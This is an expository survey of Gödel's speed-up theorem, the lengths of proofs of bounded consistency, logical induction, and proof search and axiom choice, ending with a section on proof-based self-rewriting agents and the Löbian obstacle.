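# Gödel's speed-up theorem and proof length in bounded self-trusting agents

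## Gödel's speed-up theorem and the ideas needed to state it

Gödel's speed-up theorem is a result in mathematical logic about how long proofs have to be. Kurt Gödel announced it in 1936, in a two-page abstract, "Über die Länge von Beweisen" ("On the length of proofs"). Five years earlier he had proved his incompleteness theorems, which imply that every consistent formal system with enough arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. The speed-up theorem concerns statements that a system does prove. Some of them have only enormous proofs in that system but short proofs in a stronger one, and no computable function bounds the difference.

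Proof length matters for any reasoner that can only use proofs up to a certain length, because a theorem whose proofs are all too long is hardly more useful to it than a theorem with no proof. This raises the questions of how long a system's proofs about its own reliability must be and what a reasoner gains by adopting stronger axioms. Logicians worked on both questions, and researchers who study programs that reason about themselves and each other took them up later.

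### Systems, proofs and two ways to measure them

A formal system is a fixed list of axioms and inference rules whose proofs a computer can check. A proof is a finite list of formulas ending in the theorem, where each formula is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule. The standard example of a formal system is Peano Arithmetic (PA). Its axioms cover zero, the step from each number to the next, addition, multiplication, and induction. Induction is the principle that if 0 has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it.

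PA is a *first-order* system, meaning that its variables range only over numbers. Second-order arithmetic adds variables for sets of numbers and axioms about which sets exist, third-order arithmetic does the same for sets of sets of numbers, and so on. Each order proves everything the one below it proves, and also proves that the one below is consistent, meaning that its axioms never lead to a contradiction.

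The *symbol length* of a proof is the number of characters in it when written out in full, and "length" without qualification will mean symbol length. *Step length* is the number of lines, however long each line is. Pudlák (1998) points out in *The Lengths of Proofs* that a proof never has more lines than symbols but may have far fewer, because a single line can hold a very long formula. The distinction matters because Gödel used step length, and nobody published a full proof of his theorem for that measure for 58 years.

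Proof length also depends on how a system writes numbers. The most basic name for 13 in PA is a zero with thirteen successor symbols in front of it, so a sentence that names a number N this way has more than N symbols. Logicians who study proof length therefore use binary numerals. In binary, 13 is 1101, which PA can write as 2·(2·(2·1+1)+0)+1, with 2 short for 1+1. Writing N this way takes roughly log N symbols.

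Formulas and proofs are strings of characters, so numbers can encode them, and sentences of arithmetic can then express facts about proofs. □φ is the sentence of PA which expresses that φ has a PA proof, and □_k φ is the sentence that φ has a PA proof of at most k symbols. A computer can settle □_k φ by checking all of the finitely many strings of at most k symbols, and PA can reproduce that check as a proof. A search is not guaranteed to settle □φ, because it never ends if φ has no PA proof. Con(T) is the sentence that the system T has no proof of a contradiction.

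Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is that if T is consistent and contains a modest amount of arithmetic, then T does not prove Con(T). So PA does not prove Con(PA), although second-order arithmetic does.

Löb's theorem (1955) generalizes the second incompleteness theorem. It concerns sentences of the form □φ → φ, or "if φ is provable, then φ". These sentences formalize self-trust, in which a system accepts a statement because the system itself proves it. According to the theorem, PA proves □φ → φ only when it already proves φ, which makes the self-trust redundant. When φ is 0 = 1, □φ → φ is equivalent to Con(PA), which gives the second incompleteness theorem.

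### What Gödel stated in 1936

Gödel compared proof lengths in each order of arithmetic with those in the next. Let i be any order and f any computable function. Then some sentence φ provable in ith-order arithmetic has a proof of k steps in (i+1)st-order arithmetic, for some k, but every proof of φ in ith-order arithmetic takes more than f(k) steps. This is true however fast f grows, so f(k) could be 2^k or a tower of k exponentials.

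Buss (2021) notes in *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs* that Gödel gave no proof, either when he stated the theorem or later. When proof length is measured in symbols, however, the theorem is easy to prove. The proof needs only one formal sentence, similar to the one in Gödel's first incompleteness theorem.

### A sentence whose PA proofs are all long

For a number N, let G_N be the sentence "I have no PA proof of at most N symbols." Gödel's diagonal construction makes this self-reference legitimate. For any property that arithmetic can express, it yields a sentence that PA proves equivalent to the claim that the sentence itself has that property. So PA proves that G_N holds exactly when □_N G_N fails.

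*G_N is true.* Suppose PA had a proof of G_N with at most N symbols. A computer could check that proof, and PA can reproduce any finished check, so PA would prove □_N G_N. But □_N G_N is equivalent to the negation of G_N, so PA would prove both G_N and its negation, making it inconsistent. If PA is consistent, no such proof exists, which is what G_N states.

PA proves G_N, but as we have just seen, every proof must be longer than N symbols. One such proof lists every string of at most N symbols and verifies that none of them is a proof of G_N. This proof is extremely long. PA has shorter ones, but they are still longer than N symbols.

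*PA + Con(PA) proves G_N quickly.* The only assumption in the argument for G_N that PA cannot prove is that PA is consistent. The argument doesn't depend on the value of N, so PA + Con(PA) can use a variable x in place of N and prove "for every x, G_x". (The step from "a short proof exists" to "PA proves that a short proof exists" must also be provable in PA. It is, by a standard but tedious argument.) This general proof has a fixed length of c symbols. Substituting the binary numeral of N for x gives G_N and adds a constant multiple of log N symbols.

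Let N be 10^100, whose binary numeral has 333 digits. With Con(PA) as an extra axiom, the proof of G_N has c symbols plus a small multiple of 333. Without that axiom, every PA proof of G_N has more than 10^100 symbols, while the observable universe has only around 10^80 atoms. Increasing N to 10^200 adds 332 digits to the numeral and squares the lower bound for PA.

The second incompleteness theorem follows from the same comparison. If PA proved Con(PA), the quick argument would need only PA, and every G_N would have a PA proof with a fixed number of symbols plus a multiple of log N. For large N that is fewer than N symbols, which is impossible.

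So far the gap is exponential, from about log N to N. We can get past every computable bound by describing the number with a program instead of a numeral. Let f be a computable function, and let H_n be the sentence "This sentence has no PA proof of at most f(n) symbols". H_n contains the binary numeral of n and a program for f, but not the value f(n) itself. All three parts of the argument still hold. Every PA proof of H_n has more than f(n) symbols, but PA + Con(PA) proves H_n in at most c + d·log n symbols, where c and d depend on the program for f but not on n.

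Suppose a computable function g bounds the speed-up, so that every theorem of PA with a proof of m symbols in PA + Con(PA) has a proof of at most g(m) symbols in PA. Let f(n) be the largest of g(0), g(1), …, g(n), and pick n large enough that c + d·log n is at most n. The short proof of H_n then has some length m ≤ n, but every PA proof of H_n has more than f(n) symbols, and f(n) is at least g(m). This contradicts the assumption about g, so no computable function bounds the speed-up.

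The argument uses nothing specific to PA, so it also works for ith-order arithmetic. Since (i+1)st-order arithmetic proves the consistency of ith-order arithmetic, this gives Gödel's theorem with proof length measured in symbols instead of steps.

### Why counting steps is harder

Buss credits the symbol-length theorem to Andrzej Mostowski in 1952 and to Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski in 1971, who had a very short argument from undecidability. The step-length version took longer to prove, and G_N shows where the difficulty starts. If N counts steps instead of symbols, G_N is still true and still has no proof of N steps or fewer. But each line can hold a formula of any size, so infinitely many proofs have at most N steps, and PA can no longer check them one at a time. Without that check, there is no routine reason for PA to prove G_N at all, and the theorem is about sentences that both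 systems prove.

The choice of axioms can also make step length meaningless. In *Bounded Arithmetic, Proof Complexity and Two Papers of Parikh*, Buss describes a trick, due to William Craig, in which the axioms are all formulas "A and k = k" where the number k encodes an ordinary PA proof of A. A computer can recognise these axioms by decoding k. They have the same consequences as PA, but every theorem follows in the same small number of steps, because the axiom already encodes the proof. To rule this out, the theorem has to be restricted to *schematic* systems, which have finitely many templates for axioms and rules. One such template is "P → (Q → P)", with any formulas for P and Q.

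In 1973, Rohit Parikh avoided searching through infinitely many proofs by considering their skeletons. A skeleton records the rule behind each line and the earlier lines it uses, but omits the formulas. Only finitely many skeletons have k steps. A skeleton fits a given sentence if formulas can fill all its slots consistently. Parikh worked with a version of PA whose only function symbol is successor, with addition and multiplication as relations. Every term in that language is zero or a variable preceded by some number of successor symbols, so checking whether a skeleton fits reduces to equations about those numbers. These equations involve only addition, and the theory of addition alone is complete, meaning that it proves or refutes every sentence in its language.

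Parikh used this to show that if his version of PA proves each of A(0), A(1), A(2), … in at most k steps, for some fixed k, then it also proves "for every x, A(x)". Let A(n) be the sentence that no PA proof of size at most n ends in a contradiction. Second-order arithmetic proves Con(PA), and each A(n) follows from Con(PA) in the same number of steps. PA can't prove every A(n) within a fixed number of steps, because it would then prove its own consistency. So second-order arithmetic has a speed-up over first-order arithmetic, and Parikh later extended the result to the higher orders. Jan Krajíček also proved the theorem for step length in 1989, again only for languages in which every function symbol takes a single argument.

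Ordinary PA has function symbols for addition and multiplication, so its terms can branch and Parikh's reduction no longer works. The counterpart of his "fixed k" theorem for this language is a conjecture of Georg Kreisel, which had not been proved. Buss (1994), in *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs I*, did not rely on it and gave the first publicly known proof of Gödel's full claim. The proof covers arithmetic with + and · as function symbols, and even systems that take every propositional tautology as an axiom. According to the 2021 talk, consistency statements do not seem to work here, so the proof returns to sentences about their own need for long proofs. It puts them into a simple form using the theorem about polynomial equations that settled Hilbert's tenth problem. The 1994 paper also gives a second proof that does not use self-reference.

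Buss proved something stronger than a speed-up beyond computable bounds. There is an infinite family of sentences, all provable in ith-order arithmetic, such that (i+1)st-order arithmetic can prove each of them within the same fixed number of steps, but ith-order arithmetic has no such bound. This could not happen if proof length were measured in symbols, because only finitely many proofs have at most k symbols.

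### Kruskal's theorem: a natural example

G_N is a sentence about its own proofs, and mathematicians do not usually study such sentences. In *Nichtbeweisbarkeit von gewissen kombinatorischen Eigenschaften endlicher Bäume*, a paper on unprovable facts about finite trees, Simpson (1985) takes seriously the complaint that Gödel's examples are artificial because they encode logical syntax. He presents results of the logician Harvey Friedman, who found examples that do not encode syntax.

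Kruskal's theorem and Friedman's finite form of it concern finite rooted trees. One tree *embeds* in another if its vertices can be mapped to distinct vertices of the other in a way that preserves branching points, meaning that the vertex where the paths from the root to two vertices part is mapped to the vertex where the paths to their images part. Joseph Kruskal proved in 1960 that in any infinite sequence of finite trees, some tree embeds in a later one. In Friedman's finite form, for every c there is an n such that, in any sequence of n trees whose ith member has at most i + c vertices, some tree embeds in a later one.

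Suppose we want the longest sequence of trees in which none embeds in a later one, where the first tree has at most three vertices, the second at most four, and so on. If the first tree is a root with two children, no later tree can branch, so the rest must be chains. Chains of four, three, two and one vertices can follow, making five trees in total. *Integer Thresholds in FFF* (Friedman 2006), a posting to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, gives five as the maximum. Friedman expects the maximum to be well under 100 if the first tree may have four vertices, but says that with five it goes "way out of control for a computer".

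PA proves that this last maximum exists. A computer that tried ever longer sequences would eventually stop, and the record of its run would be a proof. Freund (2016), in *Proof Lengths for Instances of the Paris-Harrington Principle*, observes that it is "pointless to ask" whether a sound system of arithmetic proves a sentence of this kind, which asserts that some search succeeds. Even very weak systems prove such a sentence if it is true, so the sensible question is how long the proof is.

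Friedman states that in the five-vertex case, every PA proof has at least A(10) symbols, where A is the Ackermann function. This function outgrows exponentials, towers of exponentials, and anything else obtained by repeating the step from one to the next a fixed number of times. In ACA, a system that adds sets of numbers to PA, 10,000 symbols are enough, or about four pages. The posting doesn't derive these figures, but it indicates where the lower bound comes from. If PA has a short proof that a search succeeds, the number found can't be too large, and the maximum in the five-vertex case exceeds the limit for proofs with A(10) symbols.

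Friedman worked out another case in more detail. Each vertex gets one of six labels, embeddings must preserve the labels, and the ith tree has at most i vertices. Again, some length n is enough to force an embedding. The weaker system in Friedman (2006), *Clarification of Smith Article*, is already far stronger than PA, and any proof in it needs at least 2^[1000] symbols, an exponential stack of a thousand 2s. That paper corrects slips in an earlier write-up of the proof. Stronger systems have a short proof, which Friedman (1998) explains in *length of proofs*. It proves the theorem for every number of labels, then sets the number to six. PA + Con(PA) proves G_N in the same way, by proving a general statement that the weaker system cannot prove and then substituting a number. The weaker system has to prove the single case directly.

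How far one can trust a figure like 2^[1000] depends on the details of the formal system, and Freund remarks that such concrete bounds are difficult to establish in full detail. Friedman replies, in effect, that the number is too large for the details to matter, since a different convention for abbreviations might only reduce the height of the stack to 998 or so. Freund's own theorem avoids the problem by giving up concrete numbers. It concerns a sequence of statements from Ramsey theory, the study of patterns that every large enough structure must contain. The nth statement has a short and natural proof if one may use induction on formulas of a certain complexity. If induction is restricted to formulas one level less complex, then for all sufficiently large n, the code number of the shortest proof grows about as fast as a function that overtakes every function PA can prove to be defined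 everywhere. This holds under any reasonable way of encoding proofs, but Freund concedes that "sufficiently large" might mean too large to have any practical significance.

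## The cost of proving one's own consistency up to a given length

A consistent system T does not prove Con(T), but a reasoner that can only handle proofs up to some length may only need to know that no proof up to that length ends in a contradiction. *Bounded consistency*, written Con_T(n), is the sentence that no proof in T of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction. If T is consistent, it proves Con_T(n) for each n, by a proof that checks every string of at most n symbols.

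Con_T(n) is a limited form of self-trust. It is equivalent to the sentence □_n φ → φ, "if φ has a proof of at most n symbols, then φ", when φ is 0 = 1, because T refutes 0 = 1 in a few lines. By Löb's theorem, T proves the unbounded version, □φ → φ, only if it already proves φ. But T proves the bounded version for every φ and n, because it can check every string of at most n symbols. If one of them is a proof of φ, then T proves φ, and if none is, T proves that □_n φ is false. Either result implies □_n φ → φ.

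So the obstacle to bounded self-trust is the length of the proof. Freund and Pakhomov (2017) point out in *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* that checking every string is hopeless for large n, because the number of candidates is exponential in n. According to Pudlák's *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (2017), Harvey Friedman showed that every T-proof of Con_T(n) has at least n^ε symbols, for some ε > 0 that depends on T, and in 1979 he asked whether proofs of polynomial length exist, meaning at most n^k symbols for some fixed k. Pudlák proved in 1986 that they do.

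### The lower bound

The lower bound comes from tracking the length of each step in Gödel's proof of the second incompleteness theorem. The most important step goes from a proof of a sentence to a proof that such a proof exists. A function h is a *proof expansion function* if, whenever T proves a sentence φ in m symbols, it proves □_m φ in at most h(m) symbols.

Pudlák's 1998 survey explains why h can be a polynomial. A computer can check an m-symbol proof in a number of steps polynomial in m, and each step depends on only a few symbols in the record of the computation so far. A proof in T can include the whole record and verify the steps one at a time.

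Take the sentence G_m from the speed-up argument, "I have no T-proof of at most m symbols", and suppose that T proves it in m symbols. Then T proves □_m G_m in at most h(m) symbols. But □_m G_m is equivalent to the negation of G_m, and T can prove this equivalence in roughly (log m)^c symbols for some constant c, since m appears in it only as a binary numeral. Together these proofs give a proof of a contradiction with n symbols, where n is about m + h(m).

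As before, T can carry out this argument once with a variable and then substitute the numeral for m, which takes about (log m)^c symbols. This gives a short T-proof that if G_m has a proof of at most m symbols, then Con_T(n) is false, or equivalently that Con_T(n) implies G_m. We can therefore extend any T-proof of Con_T(n) to a proof of G_m by adding a number of symbols polynomial in log m. Since every proof of G_m has more than m symbols, the proof of Con_T(n) must have at least nearly m.

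If h(m) is about m^k, then n is also about m^k, so m is about n^(1/k). For large enough n, this gives the bound n^ε for any ε below 1/k.

The exponent therefore depends on how briefly T can prove that a proof exists. Friedman (2017), in *Goedel's Second*, recalls that the 1979 manuscript took h to be squaring and applied it twice, which gave n^(1/4). A cleaner version of the argument applies h once and gives n^(1/2). Friedman now thinks squaring was far too pessimistic and h(m) is probably m times something like a logarithm, which would bring the lower bound close to n itself.

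### The upper bound

The usual way to prove a system consistent is to show that its axioms are true and its rules preserve truth. Every theorem is then true, so 0 = 1 is not a theorem. T cannot formalize this argument about itself, because Alfred Tarski showed that no consistent system of this kind can define truth for all sentences of its own language. But a proof of n symbols contains no formula longer than n symbols, and T can define truth for formulas of limited complexity. Pudlák's upper bound uses these partial truth definitions.

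The relevant measure of a formula's complexity is its *depth*, which is how deeply its connectives and quantifiers are nested. Let ψ(x) be the statement that every formula is true in any proof with at most x symbols and formulas of depth at most n. T can prove ψ(0), and it can prove that ψ(x) implies ψ(x + 1), because the axioms are true and each rule preserves truth. Both proofs have polynomial length. T then derives ψ(1), ψ(2) and so on up to ψ(n) in n small stages, instead of making exponentially many checks. Since 0 = 1 is not true, ψ(n) implies Con_T(n).

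The argument works for systems that have finitely many axioms and can encode finite sequences of their own objects. Pudlák also proved a polynomial bound for some systems whose infinitely many axioms follow suitable templates, including PA and Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory.

A reasoner doesn't have to search for a short proof of Con_T(n), because an algorithm can write out a T-proof of it in time polynomial in n. *Reflection principles, propositional proof systems, and theories* (2020) adds that even a weak system of arithmetic proves that the algorithm works for every n. T can therefore prove "for every n, Con_T(n) has a T-proof", but it still cannot prove "for every n, Con_T(n)", which is Con(T).

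Pudlák shows that T can prove □Con_T(n), the sentence that Con_T(n) is provable, in a constant multiple of log n symbols. The argument, carried out in T, is that if T is inconsistent then it proves everything, including Con_T(n), and if T is consistent then checking all strings up to length n produces a proof. Any proof of Con_T(n) itself needs at least n^ε symbols, so T would save nearly all of that length if it could trust its own proofs and pass from □Con_T(n) to Con_T(n). T does prove the implication □Con_T(n) → Con_T(n), because it proves Con_T(n). But a short proof of the implication, combined with the short proof of □Con_T(n), would give a short proof of Con_T(n), which is impossible. Proving this instance of self-trust therefore takes about as many symbols as proving Con_T(n) directly.

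### What a trillion symbols costs

In 1987 Pudlák narrowed the gap to a lower bound of order n/(log n)² and an upper bound of order n. Both bounds assume a formalization of first-order logic with Rosser's C-rule, which lets a proof name an object once it has shown that such an object exists. Without the rule, a proof may have to keep repeating the object's description. Pudlák expects the same lower bound to hold in some other formalizations that can imitate the rule, such as natural deduction. The upper bound also requires finitely many axioms, so it does not cover PA in its usual form.

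The upper bound comes down to order n for three reasons. First, the basic facts about truth for formulas of depth d have proofs of about d² symbols. Second, any n-symbol proof of a contradiction can be converted into one whose formulas have depth at most about √n, so d only has to go up to √n, and d² is about n. Third, T can prove ψ(n) without going through ψ(1), ψ(2), ψ(3) and so on, by replacing ψ with a stronger property that carries over to sums and products and then following the binary numeral of n. Following the numeral takes only about (log n)² symbols.

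Suppose a reasoner wants to trust T's proofs up to n = 10^12 symbols. The base-2 logarithm of 10^12 is about 40, and its square is about 1,600. Ignoring constant factors, the lower bound on the length of the consistency proof in T is about 6 × 10^8 symbols, or around 250,000 pages, and the upper bound is about 10^12 symbols. Going through every string would take more than 2^(10^12) checks, even with an alphabet of two symbols. A proof in T + Con(T) takes only a fixed number of symbols plus a small multiple of the 40 digits in the binary numeral for 10^12.

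The constants could change these figures substantially. Friedman wanted specific numbers for systems close to the way mathematicians write proofs, and describes the state of that project as "rather unclear".

Chow (2018), in *The Consistency of Arithmetic*, observes that a system's proof of its own consistency would hardly reassure anyone who doubted the system. *Convincing Edward Nelson that PA is consistent*, a mailing-list posting, applies the same objection to the polynomial bound, on the grounds that people who find T's proofs convincing presumably accept Con(T) already. Nelson, a Princeton mathematician, considered the consistency of PA an open problem.

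That seems right for someone whose trust in a proof doesn't depend on its length. A reasoner might instead trust T's proofs up to L symbols and be unsure about longer ones. A proof of Con_T(n) with L symbols would then extend the reasoner's trust if n were larger than L. But by the 1987 lower bound, n can exceed L by at most a factor of about (log L)², again ignoring constants. So a reasoner that starts out trusting only short proofs cannot come to trust enormously longer ones this way without working through long proofs itself.

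All of this concerns length in symbols. If Con_T(n) is about proofs with at most n *steps*, a polynomial upper bound still holds, according to Buss, but no general lower bound is known. The argument with G_m needs a proof expansion function, but the lines of an m-step proof can be of any length, so it is unclear how many steps T needs to prove that such a proof exists. Buss lists as an open problem whether n^ε is a lower bound here too. The answer may depend on the axioms. For example, the bound can fail if every true equation giving the sum or product of two particular numbers is an axiom, because a calculation with huge numbers then takes a single line.

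### Confidence without a proof

A reasoner that lacks the resources to prove Con_T(n) might still have good grounds to believe it. Levine (2026) notes in *Math for AI Safety* that a search for proofs within a fixed budget either succeeds or fails, whereas an agent may need graded confidence before any proof is available. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) develops a theory of such confidence.

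A *logical inductor* over T assigns probabilities to sentences each day, while a separate process slowly lists the theorems of T. Each probability serves as the market price of a share that is worth $1 if the sentence turns out to be true. The defining condition is that no trader with a polynomial-time strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount of money.

Let f be any computable function. If T is consistent, the probability that a logical inductor over T assigns to Con_T(f(n)) on day n approaches 1 as n increases. A T-proof of that sentence would need at least f(n)^ε symbols. Since f can grow faster than the inductor's running time, the inductor may have processed far fewer than f(n) symbols by day n.

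The reason is that traders could profit from low prices. Each sentence Con_T(f(n)) is a theorem of T, so a share in it eventually pays $1. If the price were below 90 cents on infinitely many days, a trader could buy on those days, wait for the theorems to appear, and make at least 10 cents per share. The trader doesn't have to prove the sentences, only write them down, and this is quick because they contain a program for f rather than the value f(n). *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) reaches the same conclusion using a program that searches for contradictions in T. If T is consistent, the program never halts, and a logical inductor learns to assign a low probability to such a program halting within f(n) steps.

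The same result holds for stronger systems. If ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, is consistent, an inductor over PA comes to assign high probability to ZFC's bounded consistency. PA may have no short proofs of this, since Pudlák conjectures that a system S has no polynomial-length proofs of bounded consistency for systems strong enough to prove S consistent.

*Logical Induction* concedes that these theorems are unimpressive on their own. A rule that treats every system as consistent until someone finds a contradiction would satisfy them too, but it would be wrong about any inconsistent system whose contradictions could not yet be found. By contrast, for any efficiently generated list of inconsistent systems, the probability the inductor assigns on day n to the nth system being inconsistent approaches 1 as n grows, even if the shortest contradictions are extremely long.

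These guarantees apply only in the long run. If we set all of an inductor's probabilities to 0 on day 23, it would still be a logical inductor, because changes on finitely many days don't affect whether it meets the definition. So we can't use the theorem to predict when an inductor will become confident in Con_T(10^12), or how confident it will be on a given day. The theorem also assumes that T is consistent, so it gives someone who doubts T no independent reason to stop doubting. And a program that acts only on proofs can't use a probability near 1, because a probability can't be a line in a T-proof.

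The inductor's probability for full consistency, Con(T), however, converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1 that need not be high. T proves neither Con(T) nor its negation, so the theorems the inductor receives never decide Con(T).

Trusting T is also different from trusting one's own future judgment, which *Logical Induction* covers in a separate theorem. Roughly, if an inductor supposes that it will later give φ a probability above p, then on that supposition it already gives φ a probability of at least p. This resembles □φ → φ, with high future probability in place of proof. Because of self-referential sentences, the theorem uses a gradual cutoff at p instead of a sharp one. For example, let φ be "my probability for this sentence on a certain later day will be below 0.5". If the inductor supposes that its later probability will be exactly 0.5, then φ is false on that supposition, and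 the inductor should give it a probability near 0. If it supposes only that its later probability will be extremely close to 0.5, it gives φ a probability of about 0.5.

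## Proof search and the choice of axioms in agents that rewrite themselves

A short proof helps a reasoner only if the reasoner can find it, and trying every string of symbols is hopeless even for a proof that fits on a page. In a 1956 letter to the mathematician John von Neumann, Gödel asked how much a method could improve on trial and error.

### The time needed to find a proof

In the letter, which Buss discusses, Gödel imagines a machine that takes a formula F of first-order logic and a number n, and decides whether F has a proof of n symbols. Let t(n) be the number of steps the best such machine needs in the worst case. Gödel stated that t(n) is at least k·n for some constant k. If t(n) were no more than about k·n or k·n², he wrote, this would have "consequences of the greatest importance". A mathematician could pick a very large n, run the machine, and drop the question if it found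 no proof. Machines could then do all the work of answering yes-or-no questions except setting up the axioms.

Gödel thought it quite possible that t(n) grows this slowly. Trial and error takes about N steps, where N is exponential in n, and he asked whether this could be reduced to about log N or (log N)². He knew of other finite problems where a clever method achieves this. Gödel's problem is now known to be NP-complete, so a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. If t(n) grew roughly as k·n² for some machine, then P would equal NP.

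Buss published a proof of Gödel's lower bound in 1995, using another self-referential sentence. Suppose a machine M correctly decides whether a formula has a proof of at most n symbols, and does so in fewer than δn steps for a very small δ. Let F state that M does not accept F within δn steps. If F is true, a record of M's run gives a proof of F with at most n symbols, so M should have accepted F. If F is false, M has accepted a formula that has no proof. The difficult part of the argument is describing M's run briefly enough to keep the proof within n symbols.

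This bound is only linear, so it doesn't rule out what Gödel hoped for. Buss argues informally against that hope. He points out that discovering mathematics is hard even for people and computers working together, and that some of that difficulty can be phrased as questions about proofs of moderate length. Because this argument rests on experience, better automated mathematics would weaken it.

### Boolos's curious inference

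In 1987 the philosopher George Boolos published an inference that separates the existence of a short proof from the ability to find one. Reading its symbols as numbers, it has five premises:

- f(x, 1) = 2
- f(1, y + 1) = f(1, y) + 2
- f(x + 1, y + 1) = f(x, f(x + 1, y))
- 1 has property d
- if x has property d, so does x + 1

The conclusion is that f(5, 5) has property d, where f is a version of Ackermann's function. The value of f(1, y) is 2y, f(2, y) is 2^y, and f(3, y) is an exponential tower of y twos. Already, f(4, 4) is a tower of 65,536 twos.

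The obvious proof starts from 1 and applies the last premise repeatedly until it reaches f(5, 5). Boolos showed that in a *cut-free* first-order calculus, where proofs cannot use lemmas, every proof has a number of steps comparable to f(5, 5). The premises do not include induction, so no general principle is available to shorten the proof.

Second-order logic can quantify over sets, which makes a short proof possible. A set is *inductive* if it contains 1, and contains x + 1 whenever it contains x. Let N be the set of things in every inductive set, and let x be *good* if f(x, y) is in N for every y in N. The first two premises imply that 1 is good. If x is good, the third premise implies that x + 1 is good too, by induction on y. Applying this four times shows that 5 is good, so f(5, 5) is in N. The things with property d form an inductive set, so f(5, 5) has property d.

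Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues (2022), in *Who Finds the Short Proof?*, gave the problem to automated provers for higher-order logic, which includes second-order logic. None of them solved it without help. The researchers then supplied two definitions, one of "inductive" and one stating that f(x, y) belongs to every inductive set. With these, three of the five provers succeeded within the limit of 300 seconds: E in 13.8 seconds, Zipperposition in 85.7 and Leo-III in 231. E's proof took 45 inferences. When the researchers combined the two definitions into one, only E found a proof, in 0.3 seconds.

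The provers worked out the lemmas by themselves, including the step from x to x + 1, but could not invent the definitions. Benzmüller and colleagues attribute this to the design of the provers, which avoid introducing arbitrary lemmas to keep the search manageable. This also excludes some short proofs from the search. *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (2026) still describes the definition as supplied by hand, after which the provers finish in milliseconds. These provers search by fixed rules, and Benzmüller and colleagues suggest that machine learning could help propose definitions.

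Extra axioms can also make a search worse. *Rare Speed-up in Automatic Theorem Proving Reveals Tradeoff* (2015) describes an experiment that added theorems to random axiom systems as new axioms. This cannot lengthen the shortest proof of a sentence, but the proofs that automatic provers found tended to get longer.

### What a new axiom buys

Gödel's letter left the choice of axioms to people. Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski (1971) showed in *Abbreviating proofs by adding new axioms* that this choice can greatly affect proof length. Let T be a formal system and α a sentence. If no algorithm decides which sentences T + ¬α proves, then for every computable function f, some theorem of T has a shortest proof of length n in T + α but no proof of length f(n) or less in T.

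Suppose a computable, increasing function f bounds the speed-up, so that every theorem of T with a proof of m symbols in T + α has a T-proof of at most f(m) symbols. For any sentence ψ, T + ¬α proves ψ exactly when T proves "α or ψ". In T + α, "α or ψ" follows directly from the axiom α, by a proof whose length m we can calculate from the length of ψ. So if T proves "α or ψ", it does so in at most f(m) symbols, and we can find out whether it does by searching all T-proofs up to that length. This would make T + ¬α decidable, which contradicts the assumption that it is undecidable.

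The assumption is easy to meet in arithmetic. *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (Saitou and Noguchi, 2026) verifies the theorem in the proof checker Lean, assuming only that T contains a modest part of PA and does not prove α. *On lengths of proofs* (Shipman, 2020) points out that adding a single new axiom can therefore have only two effects. If T already proves α, adding α saves at most the fixed number of symbols in α's own proof. Otherwise, the savings have no computable bound.

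The argument does not require α to be true. PA does not prove ¬Con(PA), so adding that false sentence to PA also gives a speed-up beyond every computable bound. Adding 0 = 1 shortens proofs even more, because every sentence then has a short proof. A reasoner that chose its axioms only to shorten its proofs would end up with inconsistent axioms.

A reasoner also can't always tell whether it needed the new axiom. Carl (2014) proves in *A Note on the Decidability of the Necessity of Axioms* that, under the same assumption, no algorithm can take a proof in T + α and decide whether T alone proves the same theorem. If such an algorithm existed, we could list all proofs in T + α of at most n symbols, keep those whose theorems T also proves, and search for a T-proof of each. The length of the longest T-proof found would give a computable bound on the speed-up. Royer (1989) shows in *Two recursion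 theoretic characterizations of proof speed-ups* that speed-up and this sort of undecidability are closely linked in general.

The speed-up theorem does not show that a new axiom α will help with any question a reasoner cares about. The sentences whose proofs become shorter have the form "α or ψ", and someone who has just accepted α has no use for them. Shipman's examples have this form, with a statement of bounded consistency as ψ.

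Natural examples partly answer this complaint. Friedman's statement about trees with six labels, described earlier, has no "or α" in it. His example for much weaker systems concerns n(4), the greatest possible length of a sequence over four letters that avoids a certain kind of repetition. If induction covers only statements that some search succeeds, any proof that n(4) exists has at least 2^[1000] symbols. One more level of induction gives a short proof. Friedman is also "morally certain" that similar statements have short proofs from large cardinal axioms, which are strong assumptions about infinite sets, but no proof in ZFC with fewer than 2^[1000] symbols.

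These examples show that a new axiom can shorten proofs of ordinary mathematical statements, but not how often it does. The gain depends on the statement being a single case of a general theorem that only the stronger system proves.

An extension of PA can also greatly shorten proofs without proving any new sentences of arithmetic. *Truth and Speed-up* (Fischer, 2014) discusses several such extensions, including ACA₀, a version of the system ACA with induction only for sets of numbers. Its speed-up over PA is greater than any tower of exponentials of fixed height. The speed-up still has a computable bound, because PA proves every arithmetical theorem of ACA₀ and a search will eventually find the proof.

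Fischer finds the same contrast among systems that add a truth predicate to PA. If the only new axioms are the sentences '"φ" is true if and only if φ', for each sentence φ of arithmetic, proofs become at most polynomially shorter. Some systems that also have axioms relating the truth of a compound sentence to the truth of its parts have speed-ups as large as that of ACA₀. The truth predicate lets these systems state and prove generalizations that PA cannot express.

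### Agents that act only on proofs

Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel machine*, proposed in 2003, is a design for a program that can rewrite any part of itself, including the part that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe its hardware, its own code, its environment and the quantity it is supposed to maximize. It makes a change only after proving that making the change now is better than continuing to search. It therefore never makes a beneficial change whose shortest proof is too long for it to find.

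The case for requiring a proof for each rewrite is that small risks accumulate. If each rewrite carries an independent 0.1% chance of disaster, a thousand rewrites carry a 63% chance of at least one. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) argue that statistical tests leave such a risk at every step. A proof is as reliable as its axioms, so if the axioms are true, more rewrites do not add risk.

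"Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle" describes an agent that takes an action only if it proves, in a system T, that the action achieves its goal. Suppose the agent wants to build a successor that follows the same rule with the same T. The agent generally can't predict the successor's actions, since otherwise it could work them out itself. It has to argue more generally that the successor will act only on a proof in T that its action achieves the goal, and that the action will therefore achieve the goal. The last step requires □φ → φ ("if T proves φ, then φ is true") for sentences φ that the agent has not proved. By Löb's theorem, T can prove □φ → φ only if it already proves φ, so the agent cannot approve the successor on this ground, a problem called the *Löbian obstacle*.

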